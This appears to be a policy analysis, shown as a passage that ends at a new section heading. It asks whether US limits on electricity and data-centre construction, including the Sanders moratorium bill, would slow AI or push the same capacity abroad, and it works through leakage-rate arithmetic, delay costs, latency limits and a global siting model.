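# Does Restricting Energy at Home Slow AI, or Move It to Other Countries?

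## The claim, the people who make it and the terms needed to test it

Data centres are buildings that house large numbers of computers. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) want more and bigger ones every year. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). In the United States, residents, environmental groups and a growing number of politicians blame data centres for higher power bills, pollution and heavy water use. Some want to limit the electricity data centres can get, and some want to stop construction outright.

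Opponents often reply that such limits would not slow AI at all. They say companies would put the same computers in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or some other country with power to spare, or China would take the lead. Either way, they argue, the country that imposed the limits would lose jobs, tax revenue and influence over the technology without becoming any safer. This reply combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

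### Compute, power and chips

*Compute* is the processing capacity of AI chips. Developers use it for training and inference. Training builds a model by feeding it vast amounts of data, from which it learns patterns. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. *Build AI in America* (2025), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains why the two place different demands on the power supply. Developers train the largest models mostly inside a single data centre, so that one site needs a great deal of electricity. Inference can spread over many smaller data centres, and it works better near users because distance adds delay. A training site needs power and chips but no customers nearby, so training should be easier to locate abroad than inference.

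Engineers measure the size of a data centre by the power it draws. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 25,000 chips that drew about 30 MW, roughly the consumption of 25,000 American households. By 2024 companies were building clusters of around 100,000 chips. Their plans for 2030 pointed to about a million chips and 5 GW for a single cluster, more than 150 times the power used to train GPT-4.

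Chips are the other scarce input, and US chip export controls limit which AI chips companies may sell to which countries. Their main target is China, and the rules change often. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. A company that wants to build abroad therefore has to consider American export licences as well as the local electricity supply.

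### How the argument arose

IFP made an early and detailed version of the relocation argument in an October 2024 study of how to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States. It estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while forecasters expected American generation to grow by only 30 GW. If those trends held, most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad. IFP added that AI firms were "increasingly looking abroad" for energy, and gave examples. Scala, an American-owned data centre company, had proposed a 5 GW campus in Brazil for AI work that the United States could not power. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in the UAE-backed AI company G42, and the asset manager BlackRock was launching a $30 billion fund with a UAE sovereign wealth fund.

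These examples give the conclusion only weak support. Scala's campus was a sales pitch, and the other two are investments, which show little about whether any American site had first failed for lack of power. The forecast is also imprecise, with IFP's estimates of global AI demand ranging from 60% to 330% of the growth in American generation. At the low end, the United States could in theory power all the world's new AI data centres, but other industries would compete for the electricity, and IFP considered much of the new supply unsuitable for data centres that run day and night because it would come from wind and solar. IFP also thought the problem could be solved. It wanted companies to build power plants next to their data centres, with gas turbines among the first, to avoid the ten-year delays it described for transmission lines and grid connections.

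RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, put the warning more plainly a few months later. *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), a newsletter item on a report that projected 327 GW of AI demand by 2030, cautioned that American companies "may be compelled to relocate AI infrastructure abroad" if the country failed to find solutions. RAND expected such a move to weaken the American advantage in AI and raise the risk of intellectual property theft. The item names no company that had moved.

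In July 2025, Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028, including 20 to 25 GW for frontier training (training the most capable models of the day). It expected to use a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. The obstacles it listed were mostly regulatory: environmental reviews and local zoning that take years, a wait of four to six years to connect a new power plant to the grid, and an average of more than ten years for a new transmission line. It pointed out that China had added over 400 GW of power to its grid in the previous year, while the United States had added several dozen. Anthropic argued that America need not "offshore the requisite infrastructure" if the government leased federal land to developers and sped up permits and grid connections. Anthropic buys this electricity and would profit from each of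 these measures.

IFP, RAND and Anthropic were all writing about an unintended shortage, and all wanted faster permits. In 2026, people began using the same argument against deliberate limits. *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), a Roll Call opinion article by former senators Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, and Kent Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, states it most bluntly: "A ban here does not stop AI from being built."

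The strongest version of the argument starts from demand for AI, which comes from all over the world and does not fall because one country refuses to host data centres. Developers can train a model anywhere that has enough power and chips. Because they are racing each other, they will take whichever site has electricity soonest, and other governments are keen to offer it. The restricting country then loses the data centres but still has to live with the AI and any dangers it brings. IFP argues that the United States would also lose some control, because American authorities have less oversight of models that companies train abroad, and American intelligence agencies can defend a data centre at home against Chinese hackers better than most host countries could.

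### Kinds of restriction and kinds of outcome

A *restrictive energy policy* is any rule that cuts or delays the electricity data centres can get. A government can apply it to power generation, for example by refusing permits for new plants or taking years to review their environmental impact. It can apply it to grid connections, as Texas did in 2026 when it paused new ones while regulators audited the backlog. Or it can apply it to the data centre itself, as New York did in July 2026 when it became the first state to halt permits for large data centres. The choice affects how companies can get around the policy. A company that cannot connect to the grid may still be able to run its own gas turbines on the site, but that doesn't help if it cannot get a permit to build the data centre.

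When a restriction blocks a project, one possible outcome is *absorption*, in which the company still builds the project in the same country, at another site or with other power. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives an example from Memphis, where a developer moved a project across the state line after it met local resistance. Another possible outcome is *relocation*, in which the company builds abroad because it could not build at home. Scala's campus in Brazil would count as relocation if an American AI company took space there because it could not get the power it needed in the United States.

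*Rival gain* can happen without any company moving. If American construction stopped for two years while Chinese companies went on installing chips, China would catch up in relative terms. *Net slowdown* is the compute that nobody builds anywhere. *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, describes a possible case. Oldham County in Kentucky imposed a moratorium (a temporary or conditional ban) that did not exempt pending applications, and a developer gave up a planned 100 MW facility there. This was a net slowdown of 100 MW if the developer never built that capacity, but absorption if it built in a willing county nearby. Both sides like to cite counts of cancelled projects, but those counts don't show whether developers built the capacity elsewhere.

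The *leakage rate* measures relocation as the extra compute that companies build abroad because of a restriction, divided by the compute lost at home because of it. Take power as a stand-in for compute, and suppose a restriction blocks 10 GW of projects. Companies rebuild 7 GW at other sites in the same country, so the loss at home is 3 GW. If companies build 1 GW of that abroad, the leakage rate is one third and the net slowdown is 2 GW. The strongest version of the relocation argument holds only if the rate is close to one.

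### The moratorium bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has prompted the argument more often than any other proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S.4214 on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the same text in the House on 24 June as H.R.9442.

Under the bill, the construction or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment. Builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites and could not start new ones. Owners could keep running existing data centres but not upgrade them, and the bill does not define upgrading. It covers any site where a company develops or operates AI models "at scale", without setting a threshold for scale, and any site above 20 MW with equipment AI needs, either liquid cooling or racks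 that each draw 20 kW or more. For comparison, the cluster behind GPT-4 drew about 30 MW.

Congress could lift the halt only by passing one or more further laws. These would have to ensure that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, and that policies are in place to prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth of AI companies with the public. Any data centre built after the halt could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. It would have to create union jobs, and the communities around it could reject it. The new laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium is over. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in large technology companies, asks for a "time-bound" moratorium and cites the Sanders bill as a strong example, but the bill has no expiry date, so the halt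 would last until Congress passed the required laws.

Section 4 of the bill, which has had much less attention, directly addresses relocation. It would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without comparable laws. It is hard to name a government that has enacted anything like the full list, so the ban would immediately cover nearly the whole world, including allies. An American company could not respond to the halt by shipping Nvidia chips to the UAE, but it could still rent capacity in existing data centres abroad, and Chinese companies could still install Chinese-made chips. The sponsors have therefore tried to prevent relocation, at a very high cost to American chip exporters, but have done little to limit rivals' gains.

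When a county refuses a data centre, the next county can take it. The AI Now Institute wants a federal rule because, it says, local bans push developers into neighbouring districts with weaker protections. A national halt would prevent most of this absorption, and the large projects it stopped would either move abroad or go unbuilt. The relocation argument applies the AI Now Institute's reasoning to countries instead of counties, and Section 4 is the sponsors' attempt to address it.

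### The case against a halt and the case for it

Most lawmakers of both parties rejected the bill when it appeared, and several cited competition with China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag", and wrote: "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, collected more reactions in *AI Relies on Data Centers*. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the moratorium "idiocy". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed renaming the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act".

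They have a stake in the issue. Virginia is among the most attractive states for data centres, partly because of a generous tax exemption, and Pennsylvania is a large producer of the natural gas that could power them. Burgum has promoted data centres on federal land. The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, objected on other grounds, predicting lost jobs and tax revenue, slower online services and higher costs for families.

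Sanders, a longtime opponent of concentrated wealth, says a moratorium would give the country "time to figure out how to ensure that AI is safe and effective". The bill's preamble lists the fortunes of several technology billionaires alongside their warnings about AI. It also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slower pace, but both men supported one only if other countries slow down too, and a halt in one country does not meet that condition. Ocasio-Cortez put more weight on electricity bills and on harms such as surveillance and sexual deepfakes, which she blamed on the lack of federal law. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine, who spoke at a rally for the bill in November, complained mainly about energy prices, a strained grid and pollution, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).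 The advocacy group Food & Water Watch hosted the rally.

The force of the relocation argument depends on which of these motives a person has. For someone who wants lower power bills in Maine, a data centre that goes to Brazil is a success. The argument is a problem only for people who want to slow AI itself or want American regulators to have authority over it.

The critics treat two separate claims as one. Fetterman, Warner and Thierer were talking about rival gain, which can happen without any company leaving the United States. IFP and RAND were talking about relocation, mostly to friendly or neutral countries, where American companies would still own or rent the machines. Relocation can even reduce rival gain. Suppose that in two years American companies would have 200 units of compute and Chinese companies 40, a ratio of five to one, and that a halt would leave the Americans with 150.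 If nothing moves, the leakage rate is zero, but the ratio falls to 3.75 to one and China has gained. If the Americans build the missing 50 units in the UAE, the leakage rate is one, the ratio returns to five to one, and China has gained nothing by that measure. Someone who says both that all the data centres will leave and that China will win has to explain why American companies would lose their lead while keeping their computers. Possible explanations include theft from less secure sites and pressure from a host government, but these need their own evidence.

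Evidence of relocation would have to include a record of what developers did after a refusal and proof that foreign sites could have got power and American chip licences in time. Rival gain depends on how many AI chips Chinese companies can make or buy, and on how much a lead in compute improves models. Anthropic's figure of 400 GW of new Chinese power is somewhat relevant to rival gain, but it covers the whole economy, and a country with ample electricity and few chips cannot train frontier models.

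### Public opinion and the next Congress

Polls show broad opposition to data centres, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In early September 2026 The New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters whether, in general, they "support or oppose the construction of data centers to support artificial intelligence" in the United States. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reported that 61% were opposed and 34% in favour. People who voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly split, with 49% in favour and 47% against. Only 38% of the sample supported a total ban on further construction, the policy closest to the Sanders bill, while 56% favoured limits.

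Opposition to data centres is stronger when they would be built nearby. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their local area, 48% strongly. Gallup told respondents that data centres use extensive land, electricity and water, which may have raised the figure, but a Fox News poll with barer wording got the same result. It asked 1,003 voters whether they favoured or opposed "the building of a data center in your area" for AI, and 70% were opposed, according to Black Engineer's *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show*. An ABC News poll asked about data centres both nationally and locally. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the partisan outlet American Journal News, reports that 66% opposed more data centres in the country and 72% opposed one in their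 community. The most recent poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* (23 November), found the lowest local opposition.

Public opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Heatmap Pro, a data service on local opposition to energy projects, found 42% of Americans opposed to them in August 2025. A year later its pollster surveyed 2,045 registered voters, and 75% opposed one near their community, as TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reported. Some of this opposition seems negotiable. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a survey in which support for statewide moratoria weakened when companies committed to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the damage to the local environment. The Times and Fox News questions do not mention China or the possibility that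 data centres would be built abroad instead, so the answers do not show how voters would weigh the relocation argument.

In an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 76% of voters opposed new data centres in their communities, and 56% called the subject a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Sanders called for a national moratorium at once. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, did too, urging his party to act on one before it lost its majority.

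The Democratic leaders have been much more careful. Before the election Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated", and Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, said Democrats had not told anyone not to build data centres. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel 2026) reports both remarks. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to chair the House committee handling the bill, endorsed a national pause in June after half a dozen towns in his district had blocked or rejected data centres. By July he was describing the pause as a threat to hold in reserve while he sought federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs. His committee colleague Kathy Castor of Florida opposes a halt. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena 2026) reported on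 3 December that another committee member, Greg Landsman of Ohio, plans a single large bill that would make data centres pay for the power and grid equipment they need. Such a rule makes electricity more expensive for data centres but still lets companies buy it.

Neither version of the moratorium bill has had a vote. LegiScan's entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no action in the Senate after the referral to committee in March. Both versions lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. If a bill then passed, it would go to President Trump, who has told communities that the only reason to refuse data centres is wanting to be "backwards and poor". Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, which is more than the Democrats have.

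## Economic reasoning and siting models: what would make a data centre move

A company that cannot get power for a planned data centre can, without leaving the country, try another county, install its own generators, rent computers from someone else or wait. It will build abroad only if a foreign site is better than all of these options. Economists have studied a similar choice by asking whether climate policy drives heavy industry out of the countries that adopt it.

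### The leakage rate as a formula

Let B be the capacity that a rule blocks, A the part that companies absorb at home and R the part that they relocate. Then:

leakage rate = R ÷ (B − A)

net slowdown = B − A − R

Suppose a rule blocks 10 GW and companies replace 6 GW of it at home, so the country loses 4 GW. If they build 3 GW of that abroad, the leakage rate is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, and the net slowdown is 1 GW.

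Of the 10 GW of blocked projects, 6 GW stayed in the country and 3 GW went abroad. The leakage rate is 75% because it measures the 3 GW as a share of the 4 GW the country lost. Under a national halt, none of the blocked projects could be built elsewhere in the country. If the leakage rate remained at 75%, 7.5 GW would go abroad and 2.5 GW would go unbuilt. If the host countries had room for only 3 GW, the leakage rate would fall to 30% and 7 GW would go unbuilt. A leakage rate measured under a small restriction is therefore weak evidence of the rate under a large one.

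A rule can also delay AI even when most of the lost capacity eventually appears in another country. If the 3 GW abroad opens a year later than the blocked sites would have, the leakage rate is zero during that year and the world has 4 GW less capacity than it would have had.

### What carbon pricing did to heavy industry

The formula comes from climate policy. Science Media Center (2025), a German service that briefs journalists on research, gives the standard example: if the European Union cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 50 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 50%.

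*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade the permits. Among the 25 modelling studies with comparable estimates, the leakage rate averaged 27%, ranging from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means that emissions outside the scheme also fell, for instance because cleaner technology spread. The rate was lower when a scheme covered more of the world's emissions. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort.

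Studies of what companies actually did found less. According to Chen and colleagues, these studies show no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods or on transfers of emissions between branches of the same firm. They do show that regulated companies set up more subsidiaries outside the area of the scheme, especially in industries that can relocate easily or need relatively little capital. The German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) attributes the generally modest results to the difficulty of relocating factories, the low carbon prices in most schemes and the measures governments took to protect exposed industries, such as free permits in the EU.

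AI differs from steel and cement in ways that could make leakage higher. Existing steelworks mostly stayed where they were, and the measured leakage was in new investment, but most AI capacity is new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. AI services can also be delivered by cable at very little cost. Electricity may be a better comparison than steel, because American states with a carbon cap can import it from neighbours without one. In one model, California's leakage rate was 45%, although the measured effects in this trade vary widely.

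A moratorium is also harsher than a carbon price, because companies cannot pay for an exemption, whereas many companies facing carbon prices even received free permits. Even low carbon prices can redirect investment, as China's pilot schemes did at an average of about $5 per tonne. But part of that investment went to other regions of China, which would count as absorption here.

Other differences point towards lower leakage. Data centres are capital-intensive, and investment leakage was weaker in capital-intensive industries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computer hardware. The comparison with those industries is imperfect, because a company can ship servers to any finished building but has to rebuild a blast furnace from scratch. The more serious obstacle to moving servers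 is that their chips may need an American export licence.

Carbon leakage also happens through fuel prices. When regulated countries burn less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. AI chips probably have a similar effect. If chip factories are already producing all they can, a halt in American data centre construction frees chips for buyers elsewhere, so compute abroad rises even if no American company moves. Export controls would limit who could buy those chips, and over several years chip makers might respond to the lost orders by expanding more slowly.

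### Why delay costs more than electricity

Epoch AI has modelled the annual cost of a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, run by one of the large cloud companies. The total is about $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to its consumption, and that electricity costs $83.40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The electricity bill follows from these figures:

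1,000 MW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 million MWh a year

7.1 million MWh × $83.40 ≈ $0.59 billion a year

Electricity is thus about 7% of the total. If its price doubled, the owner would pay another $0.59 billion a year. The remaining $7.9 billion is mostly the cost of servers, networks and buildings, which the owner bears whether or not the site has power. If the grid connection comes three months after everything else is ready, the owner wastes a quarter of that sum, or about $2 billion. That would cover the extra cost of doubled electricity prices for more than three years.

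The hardware estimate is similar. Epoch AI assumes owners must recover 24% of the price of servers each year to cover wear and the cost of capital. On $30 billion of hardware, this comes to $7.2 billion a year, or $1.8 billion a quarter.

Other estimates bring the two costs closer together, but delay still costs more than higher electricity prices. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that builds AI servers, expects a 1 GW site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion. He puts the electricity bill at $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation at about six times that. A three-month wait would then waste nearly $2 billion in depreciation, as much as doubled electricity prices would add in a year and a half. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity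 actually cost* (2025) cites estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50 to $60 billion from Nvidia. The cost of delay is roughly proportional to these figures. On Epoch's numbers, annual costs other than electricity would have to fall by about 70% before a three-month delay cost no more than a year of doubled electricity prices.

The calculation assumes the chips are sitting in the building. A company that sees a delay coming can take delivery later or install the chips elsewhere, but it then loses sales and research time instead. These losses are harder to estimate but can be large in an industry growing this fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a project planned to match the record when it opened would have only half the record capacity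 if it opened seven months late.

Connecting to the grid often takes much longer than building a data centre. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the median wait for a new American power plant to connect rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centres wait in a separate queue. In October 2025, projects totalling 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Many requests in such queues are speculative or duplicates, so the true backlog is smaller, but serious projects still wait behind them.

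*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of prices on AI's electricity use in the United States to mid-century. It adds AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates energy markets and the wider economy. When the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand changes when the price rises by 1%, was set to −0.2, −0.7 and −1.2, AI's electricity use stayed within 5% of the baseline. Electricity use was far more sensitive to economic growth. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 made it about 150% higher at mid-century.

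These elasticities are assumptions, based partly on research into internet services and Bitcoin. Kim and colleagues varied how strongly customers respond to prices but did not impose a large price increase on them. A rough calculation with Epoch's figures supports the same conclusion, though. Doubling the price of electricity raises the cost of the data centre by 7%. If the owner passes this on in full, demand for its computing falls by about 5% with an elasticity of −0.7, or about 8% with an elasticity of −1.2.

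Rules that make data centres pay for their own power and grid equipment, such as those Representative Landsman has proposed, should therefore do little to slow AI, provided that they don't add to the wait. They could speed up construction if the money paid for faster connections. They might still affect where data centres are built. Even if total demand is insensitive to price, a difference of half a billion dollars a year is enough to decide a company's choice between otherwise equal sites in Ohio and Ontario.

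### Conditions for a move

A company that loses an American site will replace it with a foreign one only if four conditions hold together:

- The foreign site has power sooner than the best remaining site at home. Plentiful electricity is not enough if the company still has to wait for a building, a substation or a gas turbine. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, a study of where the world could put its data centres, mention waits of several years for turbine parts and British grid queues of more than a decade.
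- The American government allows the company to send the chips there. A licence that arrives three months late costs as much as a grid connection that arrives three months late, and the rules may change while the site is under construction.
- The distance to users does not slow the service too much.
- The company, its customers and the American government accept the security risks, including the theft of models and pressure from the host government.

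Response time limits how far a data centre can be from its users. Qu and colleagues assume that a signal needs 0.01 milliseconds (ms) per kilometre for the round trip through optical fibre. They add 20% for detours in the cable route and 5 ms for processing, and allow 100 ms in total for services that need a prompt answer. That leaves 95 ms for transmission at 0.012 ms per kilometre, so the maximum distance is about 7,900 km. Oslo is roughly 6,200 km from Washington, so a data centre there could answer users on the US East Coast in about 80 ms. From Abu Dhabi, some 11,000 km from Washington, an answer would take about 137 ms. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could therefore serve Europe within the limit, but not the eastern United States.

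This limit does not apply to training. The developer sends the training data to the site and gets back the finished model as a set of files. Some inference is almost as flexible. A tenth of a second's delay in the first reply makes no noticeable difference to a program that spends an hour writing software, and a company can process a large batch of documents overnight on another continent. Voice conversation and robot control need much faster responses, and personal data laws can require some work to stay in the country.

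Training is harder to move in other respects. It needs a very large number of advanced chips in one place, which makes the export licence more important. Its data and methods are also among a developer's most valuable secrets. Running inference abroad also risks theft, because the company has to put a copy of the model there.

It may also become possible to split training between sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises an October 2025 report that outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. The report's forecast was that developers would build single sites of several gigawatts first. If splitting proves practical, it would make both absorption and relocation easier, since a company that could not find 10 GW at one American site could look for a dozen sites with less than 1 GW each.

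### Outbidding other users at home

Frontier laboratories can take over compute that others in the same country already use or have ordered, an option the carbon studies hardly consider.

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. It estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million units by the end of 2025, and that around 16 million were in operation. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the units in operation, and the five developers with the most compute (these two, xAI, and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half. The rest ran social media recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, scientific software and ordinary cloud customers' work. Epoch describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

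Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's 16 million units, or 3.2 million. Over the next year they want to quadruple this to 12.8 million, while the world total triples to 48 million. If a restriction removes a quarter of the world's additions, or 8 million units, the total reaches only 40 million. The two companies can still have their 12.8 million, but they need 32% of the total instead of the 27% they would have needed without the restriction. All other users get 27.2 million instead of 35.2 million, which is still more than twice what they had at the start.

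Something like this is already happening without a national restriction. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI thinks may include a large premium. Epoch also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of renting an AI chip that year. For a company that needs computing capacity quickly, an American data centre that already has power is more useful than an empty site in Norway, and its chips need no export licence.

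The frontier laboratories could not easily take over all of the other compute. Some of it is outside the United States, much of it is scattered over sites too small for frontier training, and Google and Meta will not readily give up the chips they use to select advertisements. The reserve is also shrinking. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with a 20% share of compute grow a third faster than the world as a whole, they will hold about 80% after five years. A restriction that lasted that long would hold back the frontier laboratories too.

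In the meantime, users who are outbid have to pay more, do without or go abroad. Relocation might therefore begin with routine cloud work rather than the training of the most capable models. A limit on power would also be slow to achieve what many supporters of a halt want, because the laboratories they worry about most can pay more than almost any other user and would feel the shortage last.

### Where a cost-minimising planner would build

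In October 2026, Qu and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Tianjin University published the most detailed estimate of how much could move. They reason that because moving data uses far less energy than moving electricity, it may be cheaper to build data centres where power is available and connect them to distant users by cable.

The researchers began with the locations of 12,445 existing data-centre clusters and estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions. They built a model of 149 countries that includes over 240,000 high-voltage power lines, gas pipelines, fibre networks, water supplies and available land. The model excludes places where the cost of capital would exceed the expected return. They ran it for 2030 in 36 scenarios, combining four paths for data-centre growth from the International Energy Agency with nine climate policies.

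In each scenario the model chooses where to build by minimising a single sum:

total annual cost + λ × capacity still without a connection

The annual cost covers construction and operation. The factor λ is a penalty for every unit of capacity that remains unconnected, and it plays the same role as the cost of delay in the single-site calculation. When the penalty is high, the model places a data centre in an expensive location rather than leaving it waiting. Every unit of new demand must be connected to a grid, supplied by its own generators or counted as unconnected.

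The strongest estimate in support of the relocation argument comes from Qu and colleagues, who compared two strategies. In the first, each region tries to meet its own demand with new power lines and on-site generation, and 10 to 15% of the world's data-centre capacity still faces delays in 2030. In the second, new capacity can be built anywhere that meets the model's conditions, and more than 95% of the delayed capacity can come online. If all of that capacity crossed a border, the leakage rate would be above 95% and the net slowdown would be less than 1% of world capacity.

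The United States is the largest source of relocated capacity, accounting for 45% in the slowest-growth scenario and 47% in the fastest. Canada is the preferred destination because of its hydropower, cold climate and cheap land. Its share of relocated capacity falls from 47% in the slow scenario to 29% in the fast one, as suitable sites become scarce. Norway, Sweden and Finland together take about 27% in the slow scenario. In the fast one, much of the capacity that leaves Europe goes to the Middle East, where the Arabian Peninsula has cheap energy and good cable connections.

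The planner also saves money. In the slow scenario, construction costs $9.60 per watt, 46% less than the $17.70 for building at home with on-site generation. Electricity costs fall by 17 to 20% across the scenarios. Emissions from new data centres fall by 38%, mainly because Canadian electricity is cleaner than American.

The construction costs behind these savings leave out servers and AI chips, which makes the savings less persuasive for a company. With hardware included at Epoch's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, moving abroad would cut the total cost per gigawatt from $47.7 billion to $39.6 billion, or 17%. A year with idle equipment would cost almost as much as the $8.1 billion saved. The comparison also assumes that the alternative is a site at home with its own power plant. A company that can rent a building with a grid connection in another state would save less by leaving.

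The model assumes a single planner who can place all the world's data centres at once and cares about their total cost. A real company knows much less, has to negotiate with each government, and has no reason to leave a good site for a competitor who needs it more. The model also omits local opposition, though Canadian towns may object to data centres as American towns do. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out energy security and data security, and write that the result depends on removing national barriers to data flows and to foreign data centres. Many governments are unlikely to remove those barriers by 2030.

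The model also leaves out chip export rules. It has some capacity moving to China, about 90% of it running on grid power, but an American company could not count on permission to use Nvidia's best chips there. Excluding China might change little when growth is slow, because Canada and the Nordic countries take most of the capacity, but it would matter more when good sites are scarce. The forecast for the Arabian Peninsula also assumes that the United States will grant the necessary licences.

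Despite the study's title, most of the computing in it is not AI, and servers with AI chips account for only 15% of the data-centre electricity demand it models. The study assumes that 25% of these servers' work can go anywhere, 5% has to stay close to users, and the rest can move within the 100 ms limit. These assumptions seem to understate how much work a company that mainly trains models could move. The result does not depend heavily on the 100 ms limit. Cutting it to 50 ms raised the share of capacity that remained delayed by only about 3%.

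The study models the effect of slow grids, whereas the Sanders bill would stop construction altogether. Under the bill, foreign sites would have to replace far more than the capacity stuck in queues, and Canada's falling share in the fast scenario suggests that the best locations would soon fill up. For a national halt, a leakage rate of 95% is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

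*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead forecasts where companies are likely to build, using a language model to analyse company reports, policy documents and news coverage from 2015 to 2025. The forecast puts more than 90% of leading firms' new AI capacity by 2030 in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, with large clusters in Oregon, Virginia and Ireland, where data centres already strain the grid. Tax incentives, existing networks and nearby customers seem to keep companies there. The method is less reliable than a count of actual construction, because it depends on what companies say about their plans and on how well the model interprets it. The documents also predate New York's halt on permits and the Sanders bill, so they cannot show how companies would respond if their preferred locations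 were closed to them.

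## Forecasts of whether electricity will limit American AI

A data centre needs chips, money and power, and the scarcest of them determines how much compute a country can add in a year. Suppose American companies can get enough chips for 15 GW of new data centres and enough electricity for 20 GW. A rule that removes 4 GW of the electricity would not reduce construction, because the remaining 16 GW is still more than the chips can use, but a rule that removes 8 GW would reduce it by 3 GW, to 12 GW. If electricity was already the scarcest input, every gigawatt removed would mean one gigawatt less of data centres, unless companies found other power. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on how much power American AI companies would use if they could get it, and how much they will be able to get.

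### How much power AI will want

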